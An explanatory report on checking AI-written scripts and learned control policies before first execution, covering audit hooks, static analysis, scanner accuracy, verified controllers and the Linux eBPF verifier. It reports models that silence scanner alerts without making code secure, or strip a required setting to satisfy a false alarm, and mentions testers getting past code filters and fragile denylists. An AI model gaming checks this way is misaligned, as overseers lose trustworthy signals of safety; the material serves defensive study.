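# Checking AI-generated code and learned policies before they first run

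## What does it mean to check code or a policy before it first runs?

Checking a program before it first runs means deciding whether to let it start, and under what limits, before it can affect anything outside itself. Software engineers have traditionally had time for this. One person writes the code, others read it, a test suite exercises it, and it is released to a few machines before the rest. Code from AI models often goes through none of these steps. An AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, may write a script and run it within seconds. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes developers who state what they want in ordinary language and accept the result with little or no review.

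Machines that run on learned policies raise the same problem. A learned policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Training produces this rule, so a reviewer has no written lines to read.

In one example, a user tells a coding agent to tidy a downloads folder and remove the duplicate files. The agent writes a 20-line Python script that sorts the files by type and deletes copies, then runs it a few seconds later. In another, engineers have trained a neural network to fly a small drone. The network turns camera and motion-sensor readings into motor commands many times a second, and is about to replace a hand-written autopilot.

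In a survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) points out that a perfectly aligned model can still take a dangerous action if nothing around it limits what it can do. An attacker who has manipulated the model also gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the action.

### From generation to first effect

Both examples pass through the same steps, and a check can sit at any of them.

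| Step | The folder script | The drone's network | What a check can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | The model produces 20 lines of text | Training fixes the weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour | The text or the weights, with nothing running |
| Storage | The agent saves a file, or hands the text straight to Python | Engineers copy the weights to the drone | The file, and whether it has changed since an earlier check |
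| Loading | Python compiles the script and imports other modules | The flight software reads the weights into memory | Each piece of code as it arrives |
| First instruction | The first line executes | The network computes its first output | Each requested file operation, each proposed motor command |
| First outside effect | A file moves | A motor changes speed | The effect, once it has happened |

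Code or a policy cannot affect anything outside itself until it first executes, and that can happen earlier than the table suggests. According to the release notes for Python 3.15 (October 2026), an ordinary import locates a file, reads it, compiles it and executes all of its top-level code, meaning the statements outside any function. If the agent put half of its work in a second file, importing that file also runs that half. For this reason, the agent framework in *MuninAI* (2026) keeps its sandbox, a confined environment that limits what a program can reach, active from the first import. Installed packages can also include startup files, whose code runs before the first line of any script. Python 3.15 introduced a new format for these files because it was difficult to know what ran at startup.

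Loading a network can execute code if its weights are stored in Python's pickle format, as many projects have done, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. Once loaded, the network is simpler to check than the script. It computes its outputs with arithmetic alone and affects the world only through its motor commands, so a single check on those commands covers all its actions. The script can also reach files, other programs and the network connection.

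Python supports such checks through audit hooks, which *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) introduced. An audit hook is a function that Python calls when a program compiles text into code, imports a module, executes a code object, opens a file or contacts a network address. The hook can log the event, abort the operation or end the process. A separate hook covers the opening of code files, but text passed directly to Python's compile and exec functions bypasses it, so a check placed only in that hook would miss a script that an agent never saved. Dower states that the hooks are not a sandbox, because they expose what a program does but do not by themselves restrict it.

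The timing of the check involves a trade-off. An early check can be slow and cover the whole script, but it may not have access to the contents of the folder the script will use, and the script or the folder may change before the run. Security researchers call this last problem "time of check to time of use". A late check has the actual file name from the request, but it must finish very quickly and covers only one action, without the rest of the plan.

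### When the verdict arrives

An eager check examines the whole program or policy before any part of it runs. A lazy check examines each part when it is first needed, and execution waits for the result. A deferred check lets execution begin before the result is available. The terms "eager" and "lazy" follow their use in program loading. In *PEP 810*, the proposal behind Python's new lazy imports, Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues (2025) call an import eager if the module loads and executes at the import statement, and lazy if loading and execution wait until the program first uses the imported name.

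An eager check of the folder script reads all 20 lines, and any modules they import, before any file moves. A lazy check might let the sorting begin and pause the script when it first reaches the function that deletes duplicates. If the check then rejects the script, nothing is deleted, but the files are already in their new subfolders and the job is left unfinished. With a deferred check, a second model might review the script while it is already deleting files.

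In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a single setting decides whether a check on the user's request finishes before the model starts or runs alongside it, according to *Guardrails*, OpenAI's guide to the toolkit's automatic checks. The default is to run alongside, which saves time, but the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools" by the time the check flags a problem. These checks examine the request, not generated code, but the timing problem is the same. A companion guide, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, recommends making the model wait for the check when the cost or risk of starting is too high. It also tells developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, and to pause for a person's approval before sensitive steps such as shell commands.

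The unchecked window is the time between first execution and the moment a verdict takes effect. It includes the time needed to stop the program after the verdict. If the script handles 200 files a second, a deferred check takes three seconds, and killing the process takes another half second, the script will have handled 700 files before it stops. In the same time, a drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover 35 metres. Eager and lazy checks leave no such window for the code and faults they cover, but they may leave one for everything else.

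### Specifications, false alarms and missed faults

Checking code or a policy requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code or policy must or must not do, for example "the script deletes nothing outside the downloads folder" or "the drone stays at least two metres above the ground". Lahiri separates writing specifications from verifying that they hold, and compares three ways to verify them. Tests try a finite number of inputs. Runtime checks examine every actual execution, but detect an error only when it occurs. Proofs cover all possible inputs, but require much richer specifications.

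A check can fail by passing a program that violates the specification (a missed fault) or by rejecting one that does not (a false alarm). A sound check never misses a fault of the kind it looks for, and a complete check never raises a false alarm. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, shows that the same mistake can be either a missed fault or a false alarm, depending on what counts as a violation. Suppose an analysis wrongly concludes that part of a program can never run. A style checker that warns about dead code would then raise a false alarm, but a compiler that deletes dead code would remove something the program needs, which is a soundness failure.

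The word "sound" is also ambiguous. Smaragdakis (2016) noted in an invited talk that researchers who analyse programs without running them call an analysis sound if it catches all bugs, while those who analyse running programs typically mean that it warns only of real bugs. Here, "sound" has the first meaning.

No general method achieves both soundness and completeness. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the case for formal verification, traces this to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in the early 1950s that every non-trivial property of program behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. As Meyer stresses, this rules out a universal checker, but a tool can still give a definite and correct answer about many individual programs. A 20-line script may well be one of them. An ordinary feed-forward network always computes a single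 output in a fixed number of arithmetic steps, so the obstacle to checking such outputs is the enormous number of cases rather than Rice's result.

A check that rejects everything is sound, so a useful check must also keep false alarms to a tolerable rate, which is harder when faults are rare. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 scripts, of which 10 would destroy something the user wanted. A check that rejects 9 of those 10 and also 50 harmless scripts catches 90% of the faults, but only 9 of its 59 rejections, about 15%, are justified. Meyer calls this share precision, and considers a low value nearly as bad in practice as missed faults, because people stop using a tool when its useful warnings are lost among irrelevant ones. Agent frameworks already have a similar problem. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public misuse reports across 13 frameworks, which found that the usual choice was between unrestricted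 access to files and constant requests for approval.

Most tools for real languages are not fully sound. Some researchers call such tools "soundy", meaning that they are sound except for language features the analysis cannot yet handle. Meyer's example of a hard feature is reflection, which lets a program inspect or change its own structure as it runs. A claim of soundness therefore needs to come with a list of the features it excludes.

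### What a passed check can establish

"The code passed" can mean that the code cannot harm its host, that it satisfies a stated rule, or that it does what the user asked. Code can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, checks small programs called eBPF programs before it accepts them, to protect the host. The eBPF documentation explains "safe" as not breaking the kernel in any way and not violating the system's security model. A program must also terminate within a reasonable time. The check does not cover whether the program does anything useful or decent, and the security vendor Upwind describes the kernel's checker as "not a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing". A sandbox can similarly protect the host from the folder script. But the script needs write access to the downloads folder to do its job,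 so it can still empty that folder even when perfectly confined.

A rule can forbid that. "Delete nothing" is precise, and a checker or a guard can enforce it without a definition of tidiness. The drone's minimum height works the same way. But neither rule ensures a tidy folder or a completed flight. A script that does nothing, for example, satisfies "delete nothing" and leaves the folder untidy.

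Whether code does what the user asked is by far the hardest property to establish, because someone first has to write the request down precisely. In Lahiri's example, "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] can mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that repeats, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A script that followed the second reading without any programming errors would delete every copy of any picture the user had saved twice in the photo folder.

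A program can meet its specification and still not do what the user wanted, because the specification itself may be inadequate. Lahiri describes a model-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty result always satisfies it. Similarly, a script that deletes everything in the folder satisfies "every remaining file was there before, and no two are identical". Only the user can confirm that a specification matches the intention, and Lahiri regards this as the central bottleneck. A partial remedy is to ask the user about concrete cases. A system called TiCoder finds inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code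 correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems, and answering the questions takes some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

A trial run is weaker evidence that code is correct than it looks. The framework in *MuninAI* labels each piece of generated code as executed, compiled or linted (scanned for suspicious patterns), so that users do not mistake code that never ran for code that did. Even the "executed" label shows only that the code ran without an error. Similarly, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network's strong benchmark performance does not establish that the whole machine will behave correctly or fail safely in conditions nobody foresaw. The drone's network may recognise obstacles very well in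 the benchmark's images and still respond badly to a gust of wind.

### Runtime verification in the strict sense

In computer science, "runtime verification" strictly means using a monitor to compare a running system's trace, the sequence of events so far, with a specification, so the term does not cover every check made around the time of a run. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) defines runtime verification mathematically. If ‖φ‖ is the set of executions that a property φ allows, the monitor decides whether one execution belongs to ‖φ‖. Model checking, which analyses a model of the system in advance, must show that every execution the system can produce belongs to that set.

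A monitor has data on only the beginning of an execution, so it often cannot determine whether the whole execution will follow a rule. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives it three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. If the rule is that the folder script deletes nothing, the verdict is still inconclusive after ten harmless moves, because the eleventh operation could be a deletion. The verdict becomes false at the first deletion, or true if the script finishes without one. For the drone's minimum height, a monitor with no model of the drone can reach "false" at any moment but cannot reach "true" while the drone is still flying.

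A "false" verdict also comes too late to prevent the event that caused it, unless the monitor receives the request before the system carries it out. Monitoring only completed events is therefore a deferred check, while a guard that intercepts requests can be a lazy check. This report covers both, along with checks made in the last seconds before a run, when there is no trace yet and the only evidence is the code or the network itself.

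## What can be found in generated code without running it?

Static analysis examines a program without running it. It needs no test inputs and no safe place to run the code, so it suits the few seconds between generation and first execution. The simplest tools search the program's text. Others parse the text into a tree that shows its structure, or follow data from one statement to the next. These deeper methods take longer but find faults that a text search misses.

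### Three analyses of one script

Suppose the coding agent tidies the downloads folder with this script:

```python
 1  from os import listdir, system as run
 2  from os.path import getsize
 3
 4  # os.system("rm -rf ...") would be too risky here
 5  folder = "downloads"
 6  seen = set()
 7  for name in listdir(folder):
 8      path = folder + "/" + name
 9      size = getsize(path)
10      if size in seen:
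11          run("rm " + path)
12      seen.add(size)
13  run("ls " + folder)
```

The script has two faults. Line 11 pastes a file name into a command for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If the file is named "holiday photo.jpg", the shell splits the name at the space and tries to delete two files, "downloads/holiday" and "photo.jpg", the second of which is outside the downloads folder. A stranger could also add their own command by sending the user a file with a carefully chosen name. Line 10 treats any two files of the same size as duplicates, so the script can delete a picture that has no copy.

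A text search looks for suspicious strings. A search for `os.system(`, the Python function that passes text to the shell, finds only line 4, which is a comment and does nothing. It misses line 11 because line 1 renamed the function `run`. A search for "rm " would find line 11, but also any message containing the word "confirm".

A syntax tree represents each call, assignment and loop as a node. The tree omits comments, and the node for line 1 records that `run` means `os.system`. A rule such as "report every call to `os.system` whose argument is not a fixed string" therefore finds line 11. It also reports line 13, which is harmless because `folder` always holds the same word. The rule checks only the form of the call, not which values a variable can hold.

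Data-flow analysis tracks those values. Its security version, taint analysis, starts with a list of sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and a list of sinks, where it can do harm. In this script the file names are a source and the shell is a sink. The analysis marks `name` as untrusted in line 7, passes the mark on to `path` in line 8, and raises an alarm when `path` reaches the shell in line 11. Only fixed text reaches the shell in line 13, so the analysis raises no alarm there.

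| Line | What it does | Text search for `os.system(` | Syntax-tree rule | Data-flow analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing (a comment) | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| 10 | Treats files of equal size as duplicates | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 11 | Passes a file name to the shell | Missed | Found | Found |
| 13 | Runs a fixed, harmless command | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |

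All three methods miss the fault in line 10, because comparing file sizes is not suspicious in itself. If the agent replaced line 11 with Python's own function for deleting a file, the data-flow alarm would rightly disappear, but the script would still delete the wrong pictures.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) describe in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* how common tools use these methods. Bandit builds the syntax tree of a Python program and runs security checks on it. Semgrep applies rules written in a notation that resembles the source code. CodeQL loads the program into a database and tracks data across functions, which makes it too slow to run after every line a model writes. Taint analysis relies on fixed lists of sources and sinks, so it would miss line 11 if the lists left out file names.

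### How often generated code is insecure

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 105 tasks from 41 open-source C and C++ projects. Each task was based on a change in which a human developer added a feature and introduced a memory-safety vulnerability, a fault in how a program reads or writes memory. The agent received the project as it stood before that change and had to add the same feature. The best pairing, the SWE-agent framework with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct code in 46.7% of tasks and code that was both correct and secure in 23.8%. About half of its working solutions therefore either contained the original vulnerability or drew a new warning from the static analyzer Semgrep.

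Newer models write working code far more often, but security still lags. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six frontier models on 450 tasks. They passed the functional tests in 73.6% to 91.3% of cases, but no model passed both the functional and the security tests in more than 25.1%. The tasks differ from those in *SecureVibeBench*, so the similar figures do not mean that models have failed to improve. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found a close correlation between coding ability and security across thirteen models. Even so, on SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to existing projects, every frontier model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

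In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), every agent tested on C and C++ projects, including those using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. For separate web back ends, a general instruction to follow good security practice helped all three agents substantially.

These benchmarks mostly count weaknesses that an attacker could exploit later. Only some of these would do damage during a script's first run, for instance when the input is already awkward or hostile, like the file name in line 11. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many short scripts would harm their user within seconds.

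### How well the scanners do

Scanners find few of these weaknesses unless the weakness has a recognisable form in the code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working Python programs from three models and compared the alerts with independent judgements of security. On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark where many weaknesses have no such form, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs failed a security test, and the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those that failed.

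On another benchmark, RiskyPy, the scanners flagged 80.0% to 93.8% of the insecure programs. But its creators had chosen tasks whose solutions set off the scanners, and the scanners also flagged most of the secure programs. For the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 47.6% of flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all working programs, so an alert was almost no evidence that a program was insecure. The study used untuned standard rules and did not test a data-flow tool such as CodeQL, which might have done better.

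A manual review by Chen and colleagues also found many false alarms. Of 120 agent-written programs that Semgrep had flagged, 11.4% were vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under particular conditions and 49.6% were not vulnerable.

Meta's CodeShield, which combines Semgrep rules with text patterns, has better published figures. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Meta's security toolkit for AI agents, reports that CodeShield had a precision of 96% and caught 79% of the insecure code (its recall). *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) had already reported the same two figures for Meta's Insecure Code Detector, based on 50 hand-labelled code samples per programming language.

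CodeShield is fast enough to run before every execution. Its quick scan takes about 60 milliseconds and is enough for about 90% of inputs. If the quick scan finds something suspicious, CodeShield runs a more thorough scan, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. This keeps the typical delay below 70 milliseconds, but faulty code that the quick scan passes never gets the thorough scan.

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) later reported a lower detection rate for CodeShield. In a test on 470 unsafe and 164 safe Python samples, CodeShield blocked 68% of the unsafe samples and allowed 93% of the safe ones. The paper promotes a rival tool, and its unsafe samples included endless loops and deadlocks, which are harder for a scanner that looks for insecure coding patterns to detect.

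About three-quarters of the samples in that test were unsafe, so roughly 97% of CodeShield's rejections were correct. If only 10 in 1,000 scripts were harmful and the detection rates stayed the same, fewer than one in ten rejections would be correct.

### Returning the rejection to the model

A false alarm wastes a person's time when that person wrote the code, but an agent can send the rejection straight back to the model and ask for another version. *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in an agent that answers questions about the positions and movements of objects in images and video. The agent writes one short block of Python at a time and gets the result before it writes the next. Before each block runs, a checker parses it into a syntax tree and rejects forbidden modules and unsafe built-in functions. After a rejection, the system adds a short error report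 to the model's context and asks the model to revise the code.

The checker examines each block just before that block runs, so earlier blocks have already run by the time it rejects a later one. Their variables also stay in memory, and a checker that parses only the newest block has no record of what an earlier block stored under a harmless-looking name.

Whether the revised code is better depends on the model and the alert. Lunghi and colleagues tested a method that stops the model as soon as Semgrep raises an alert, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, and adds the alert to the prompt. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Two older and smaller Qwen2.5 models did not improve significantly and often broke the program when a fix required restructuring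 it.

False alarms did the most damage when they contradicted the task. In one benchmark, each program had to accept network connections from outside its container so that the tests could reach it. A Semgrep rule warns against the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. Human developers tend to ignore false alarms, which leaves working code intact.

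A model can also eliminate a scanner's alerts without making the program secure. On RiskyPy, four methods of feeding scanner results back to the model were each tested on three models, and the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. A separate AI judge found a significant gain in security in only 2 of the 12. The judge is imperfect, but so are people, since two experienced engineers who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 66% of them.

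### An audit of 174 model-written controllers

Static checks can also cover programs that control machines. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python controllers for a simulated steel mill, which rolls a hot slab thinner in several passes. For each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It does the job of a learned policy in code that engineers can read.

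The authors ran 52 searches for good controllers and audited 174 of the results, 18 from the most successful search and 156 from a separate campaign of 15 searches. The audit begins with 29 checks on the syntax tree, in eight categories. Several concern the action mask, a list of the actions that are physically possible at a given moment.

| Category | Checks | Faults it looks for |
|---|---|---|
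| Structure | 4 | Wrong inputs, missing return values, global variables, class definitions |
| Security | 6 | Imports, file access, running text as code, forbidden modules |
| Action mask | 3 | Ignoring the mask, or having no alternative when it forbids an action |
| Output limits | 3 | Actions outside the permitted range |
| Division | 2 | Possible division by zero or invalid numbers |
| Use of inputs | 4 | Ignoring important measurements, such as the rolling force |
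| Return paths | 3 | Unreachable paths, results of the wrong length, no default action |
| Control logic | 4 | Ignoring the slab's thickness, or always giving the same output |

The audit produced many warnings but no errors. For example, 45% of the controllers contained a division with no protection against dividing by zero. In the most successful search, one controller kept information between passes in a global variable, and most of the later ones had no explicit alternative for a forbidden action. Many of the security warnings in that search were false alarms, because the check did not recognise helper functions that the model had defined inside the controller. The number of warnings was a poor measure of quality, as better controllers tended to be slightly longer and to trigger slightly more checks.

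The next layer, interval analysis, calculates the range of values each variable can take. If the slab is between 5 and 110 mm thick and the target is between 5 and 15 mm, the difference must lie between −10 and 105 mm. For 55% of the controllers, this method could not confirm that the thickness reduction stayed within its limits.

The authors also wrote 11 rules about how a controller should behave, and used the theorem prover Z3 to test whether any permitted input could break them. Z3 proved three safety rules for all 174 controllers: they never roll the slab thinner than the target, never exceed the mill's limit for one pass and never request a negative reduction. It did this by showing that every action the mask permits is safe. Because the simulator enforces the mask before each pass, the perfect score is due at least as much to the mask as to the controllers.

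Other rules describe sensible behaviour, for example that the mill should roll more slowly when the force rises. Z3 proved this rule for 45 controllers, found a counterexample for 2 and could not decide the other 127. The last layer ran each controller on 207 test inputs to cover what Z3 could not. These runs showed that 92 controllers never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature, and that 13 sometimes removed less from a thicker slab than from a thinner one. All the layers together took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller, so a check can be fast enough to complete before a first execution even if it includes proofs and test runs.

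The audit software also had faults. Errors in its simulated action masks made 22 controllers appear to break safety rules or output limits. A more serious error affected the proofs. When the software could not translate an assignment for Z3, it kept the variable's old value. This led to invalid proofs that a thicker slab always gets at least as large a reduction for 63 controllers, including the best one, which breaks that rule. With the corrected software, Z3 could not decide the rule for any of the 174 controllers.

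The best controller also had a fault that none of the 11 rules covered. In a simulation with a target of 2 mm, the slab reached 5.400015 mm when the largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm. The controller finishes the job only if one pass can remove all the remaining excess, which was 0.000015 mm over the limit. Instead, it kept requesting a reduction of 0.5 mm until the simulation ended, and the simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm. The controller broke no safety rule, because doing nothing is safe. According to the paper, a one-line rule requiring progress would have caught the fault.

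### Why no analyser can be right about every program

Better rules and software would have prevented several of these failures, but no improvement can produce a checker that is always right about what programs do, because Rice's theorem rules one out. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a script will delete a file could also be used to tell whether any calculation ever finishes. Someone could take a program that only calculates, write a script that runs it and then deletes a file, and use the checker on that script. The script deletes the file only if the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could try every possible state, but there are far too many states for this to help.

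An analyser that always gives an answer must miss some faults, raise some false alarms or accept only programs in a restricted language. Allowing it to answer "don't know" leaves the same trade-off, because the system must still run the program or refuse it. Semgrep and Bandit accept any Python program, and both miss some faults and raise some false alarms. The Linux kernel's checker for eBPF programs instead limits what a program may contain.

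STELP, a tool by Shinde and colleagues, applies such limits to Python. An administrator lists the permitted language features, packages and functions, and STELP rejects code that uses anything else. In the authors' test, it blocked all 470 unsafe samples and ran 98.1% of the safe ones. However, they had chosen the permissions so that the safe samples in that test could run, so a new kind of task might produce more false alarms. In a separate speed test, the median delay was 0.19 milliseconds. Some of STELP's checks happen while the code runs. A time limit stops deadlocks and some endless loops, and in one worked example STELP blocks a forbidden network connection only when the program reaches that line.

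### Why Python and shell commands are especially hard

In Python, what many expressions do is not settled until they run. The expression `item.remove(x)` removes an entry if `item` is a list, but deletes a file if `item` is Python's `os` module. A variable can hold either, so an analyser has to work out every value `item` could have at that line. A program can also assemble a function's name from pieces of text, or turn text into new code and run it. If the text comes from a file or a website, the code does not yet exist when the analyser runs. A checker can forbid these features, but Python's standard library uses some of them.

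Shell commands are even harder to check, because the shell rewrites each command before running it. It replaces variables with their values and wildcards with the names of matching files. For example, `rm -r "$DIR"/*` empties a single folder if DIR contains that folder's name, but tries to delete everything on the system if DIR is empty. Most shell commands also start other programs, whose code is not part of the script.

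This flexibility weakens denylists, which are lists of forbidden commands. Rashidi cites a study that found 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 real denylists fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Filters on generated Python have a similar weakness. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's security testers got past the filter in a library that turns questions about data into Python code. The testers recommend keeping such filters as an additional defence and running the code in a sandbox to limit the damage when a filter fails.

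## How does the Linux kernel decide whether to run code it has never seen?

The Linux kernel checks every eBPF program before running it. These small programs run inside the kernel and add functions to it, such as filtering network packets or recording which files a process opens. An ordinary program that uses a wrong memory address usually crashes alone, but the same mistake inside the kernel can crash the whole machine. The kernel therefore refuses any eBPF program that its checker, the verifier, cannot show to be safe.

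Developers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust. A compiler translates them into bytecode, which uses a simple instruction set with 11 64-bit registers. The verifier examines the bytecode when someone asks the kernel to load the program. If the program passes, a second compiler inside the kernel turns the bytecode into machine code, which runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of a packet. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a check, because the verifier may reject programs that are safe.

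### What the verifier checks

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes a two-step check. In the first step, the verifier examines the control flow, the orders in which instructions can run, and rejects any program with unreachable instructions. The page also describes a ban on all loops, but current kernels accept loops if the verifier can establish that they end.

In the second step, the verifier simulates the program along every path. At each point, it records what each register could contain for any input: nothing yet, a number within some range, or a pointer (a memory address) to a particular area. It then checks each instruction against this record.

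| What the verifier checks | Example of a program it refuses |
|---|---|
| Control flow | A loop with no limit that the verifier can establish |
| Register contents | Reading a register before anything has written to it |
| Memory bounds | Reading byte 20 of a packet without first checking the packet's length |
| Pointers | Using the result of a table lookup without checking that the lookup found anything |
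| Helper functions | Calling a kernel function that programs of this type may not use |
| Resources | Obtaining a network socket from the kernel and never releasing it |

The number of paths can double at every branch, so the verifier skips a path if it has already approved the same point under conditions at least as broad. It also rejects the program if it reaches its limit on how many instructions it will examine.

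### An index into an eight-element array

Suppose a program reads one byte from a packet, stores it as `i`, and uses it as an index into a table of eight one-byte entries, numbered 0 to 7. A byte can hold any value from 0 to 255, so the program could read far beyond the table. The verifier rejects the program because nothing in it guarantees that `i` is at most 7, even if no packet will ever contain a larger value.

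The developer can fix the program by writing `i & 7`, which keeps the lowest three bits of the index and sets the rest to zero. The verifier records both the range of a number and the state of each bit, with x for an unknown bit:

| Operation | Possible range | Lowest eight bits | Reading the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a byte into `i` | 0–255 | xxxxxxxx | Refused |
| Calculate `i & 7` | 0–7 | 00000xxx | Accepted |

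The kernel tracks the bits with a pair of numbers (v, m). The 1s in m mark the unknown bits, and v holds the values of the known bits. The pair represents every number x for which x & ¬m = v, where ¬m is m with every bit flipped. After the masking, v is 0 and m is 7, which leaves the numbers 0 to 7.

The accepted program may still be wrong. If the packet contains 13 (1101 in binary), the mask turns it into 5 (0101), and the program reads the wrong entry. A comparison such as `if (i > 7) return 0;` avoids this by returning early for values above 7. On the path that continues, the verifier again records a range of 0–7. It accepts both versions because both stay inside the table.

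Tracking becomes less exact when the verifier has to combine several pieces of information about a value. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, by Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), explains that the verifier keeps four ranges for each register, because the same bits can represent signed or unsigned numbers of 32 or 64 bits. In one of the paper's examples, the range is 10–14 and the bit pattern is 1x0x, which allows 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 fit both, but the kernel's fast method narrows the range only to 10–13. This is sound because the range still includes every possible value. However, the verifier could refuse an operation that is safe for 12 and 13 but not for 10.

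### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

A related weakness caused problems for more than three years. Suppose the recorded bits show that a number is exactly 15, its recorded range is 0–15, and the program has a branch for numbers up to 10. That branch can never run, but an older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it explored the branch anyway. The range and the bits then contradicted each other, and the verifier reset the range to "any value". It could then reject the whole program because an instruction in that branch appeared unsafe.

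In one production outage, the check rejected valid programs from Cilium, networking software for clusters of servers, after a machine restarted, and the entire cluster lost connectivity. Rejecting a program is therefore not always safe, because other systems may depend on it. Vishwanathan and colleagues developed a quick test that detects contradictions that make a branch impossible and skips that branch, with an average overhead of 1.48%. The kernel has adopted the test's core operation.

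Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, examined 72 code changes that developers had made to get past the verifier in three projects, including Cilium. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. The most common workaround was to split or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits, which developers did in 27 cases. In another 22, they rewrote their source code so that the compiler would produce bytecode the verifier could follow. Nine cases involved bugs in the verifier.

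BMC, a cache outside the three projects, in principle needed only two eBPF programs. Its developers had to split it into seven to stay within the limits in force at the time, which made it harder to maintain and slower when the parts had to share data.

The 72 changes show why false alarms occur but not how common they are, because the researchers searched specifically for changes related to verifier problems. For *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced a broader sample of 235 rejections from developer forums, project records and the kernel's own tests. The program was at fault in 191 cases. In the other 44, or 19%, the source code was correct and the problem was in the compiler, the set-up or the verifier. Of the 191 faulty programs, 24 used a number without a proper limit as an offset or length, much like the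 array example. The sample still consists of reported problems and test cases, so 19% is not the false-alarm rate for eBPF programs in general.

Jia and colleagues propose Rex, a system that removes the separate verifier. Developers write in a restricted form of Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and a timer stops programs that run too long. The drawback is that the kernel's safety then depends on the Rust compiler, which is much larger than the program it checks. Developers can also attach a proof to a program, which the next section covers.

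### Better error messages and AI repairs

When an agent sends a rejection back to the model for repair, the verifier's error message is often unhelpful because it identifies the instruction where the check stopped. In the array example, the message identifies the instruction that reads the table, but the missing limit belongs before that instruction. Zheng, Ji and colleagues found that 47% of the rejections carried the same generic error code, "invalid argument", and that one message had nine different causes.

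The tool bpfix uses the verifier's detailed log, which lists register contents after each instruction. It works out which fact the verifier needed and, where possible, the point after which the verifier could no longer establish it. For example, a program may check a packet's length correctly, but the compiler may then rearrange the code so that the verifier no longer recognises a register as a pointer to that packet. The bpfix report shows both where this happened and the later instruction that the verifier rejected.

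A test of the reports used 75 repair tasks. Each model received a faulty program with either the original log or the bpfix report, and had one attempt to fix it. A repair counted only if the program loaded and then passed tests of its intended behavior.

| Model | Repaired with the original log | Repaired with the bpfix report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
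| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 of 75 | 8 of 75 |

With a second attempt, Qwen3.6 repaired 30 programs using the log and 44 using the report. For GLM 5.2, the gap shrank from ten tasks to five, so part of the report's benefit may disappear when an agent can try again. The experiment also left out the strongest models of 2026, which may need less help.

Many repairs passed the verifier but were still incorrect. With the original log, 53 of Qwen3.6's 75 attempts loaded, but 31 of those failed the later tests. With the bpfix report, 64 loaded and 26 of those failed. Fixing the array example with a mask could cause this kind of failure, since the program would load but return the wrong entry.

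### A safe scheduler can still starve programs

AI models have also written much larger eBPF programs, including schedulers, which decide which task runs on which processor and for how long. Since version 6.12, Linux has accepted schedulers written as eBPF programs through a system called sched_ext. A scheduler tuned to one kind of work can be faster than the general-purpose default, but writing one normally requires a kernel expert.

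A memory-safe scheduler can still leave a task waiting forever, a problem called starvation. Suppose a scheduler keeps one queue for a web server and another for everything else, and uses the second queue only when the first is empty. The verifier accepts it because each call reads valid memory, picks a task and returns within microseconds. But on a busy machine, the web server's queue may never be empty, and a backup program in the other queue would then never run. The verifier cannot detect this because it checks what can happen within one call, while starvation results from choices made over many calls.

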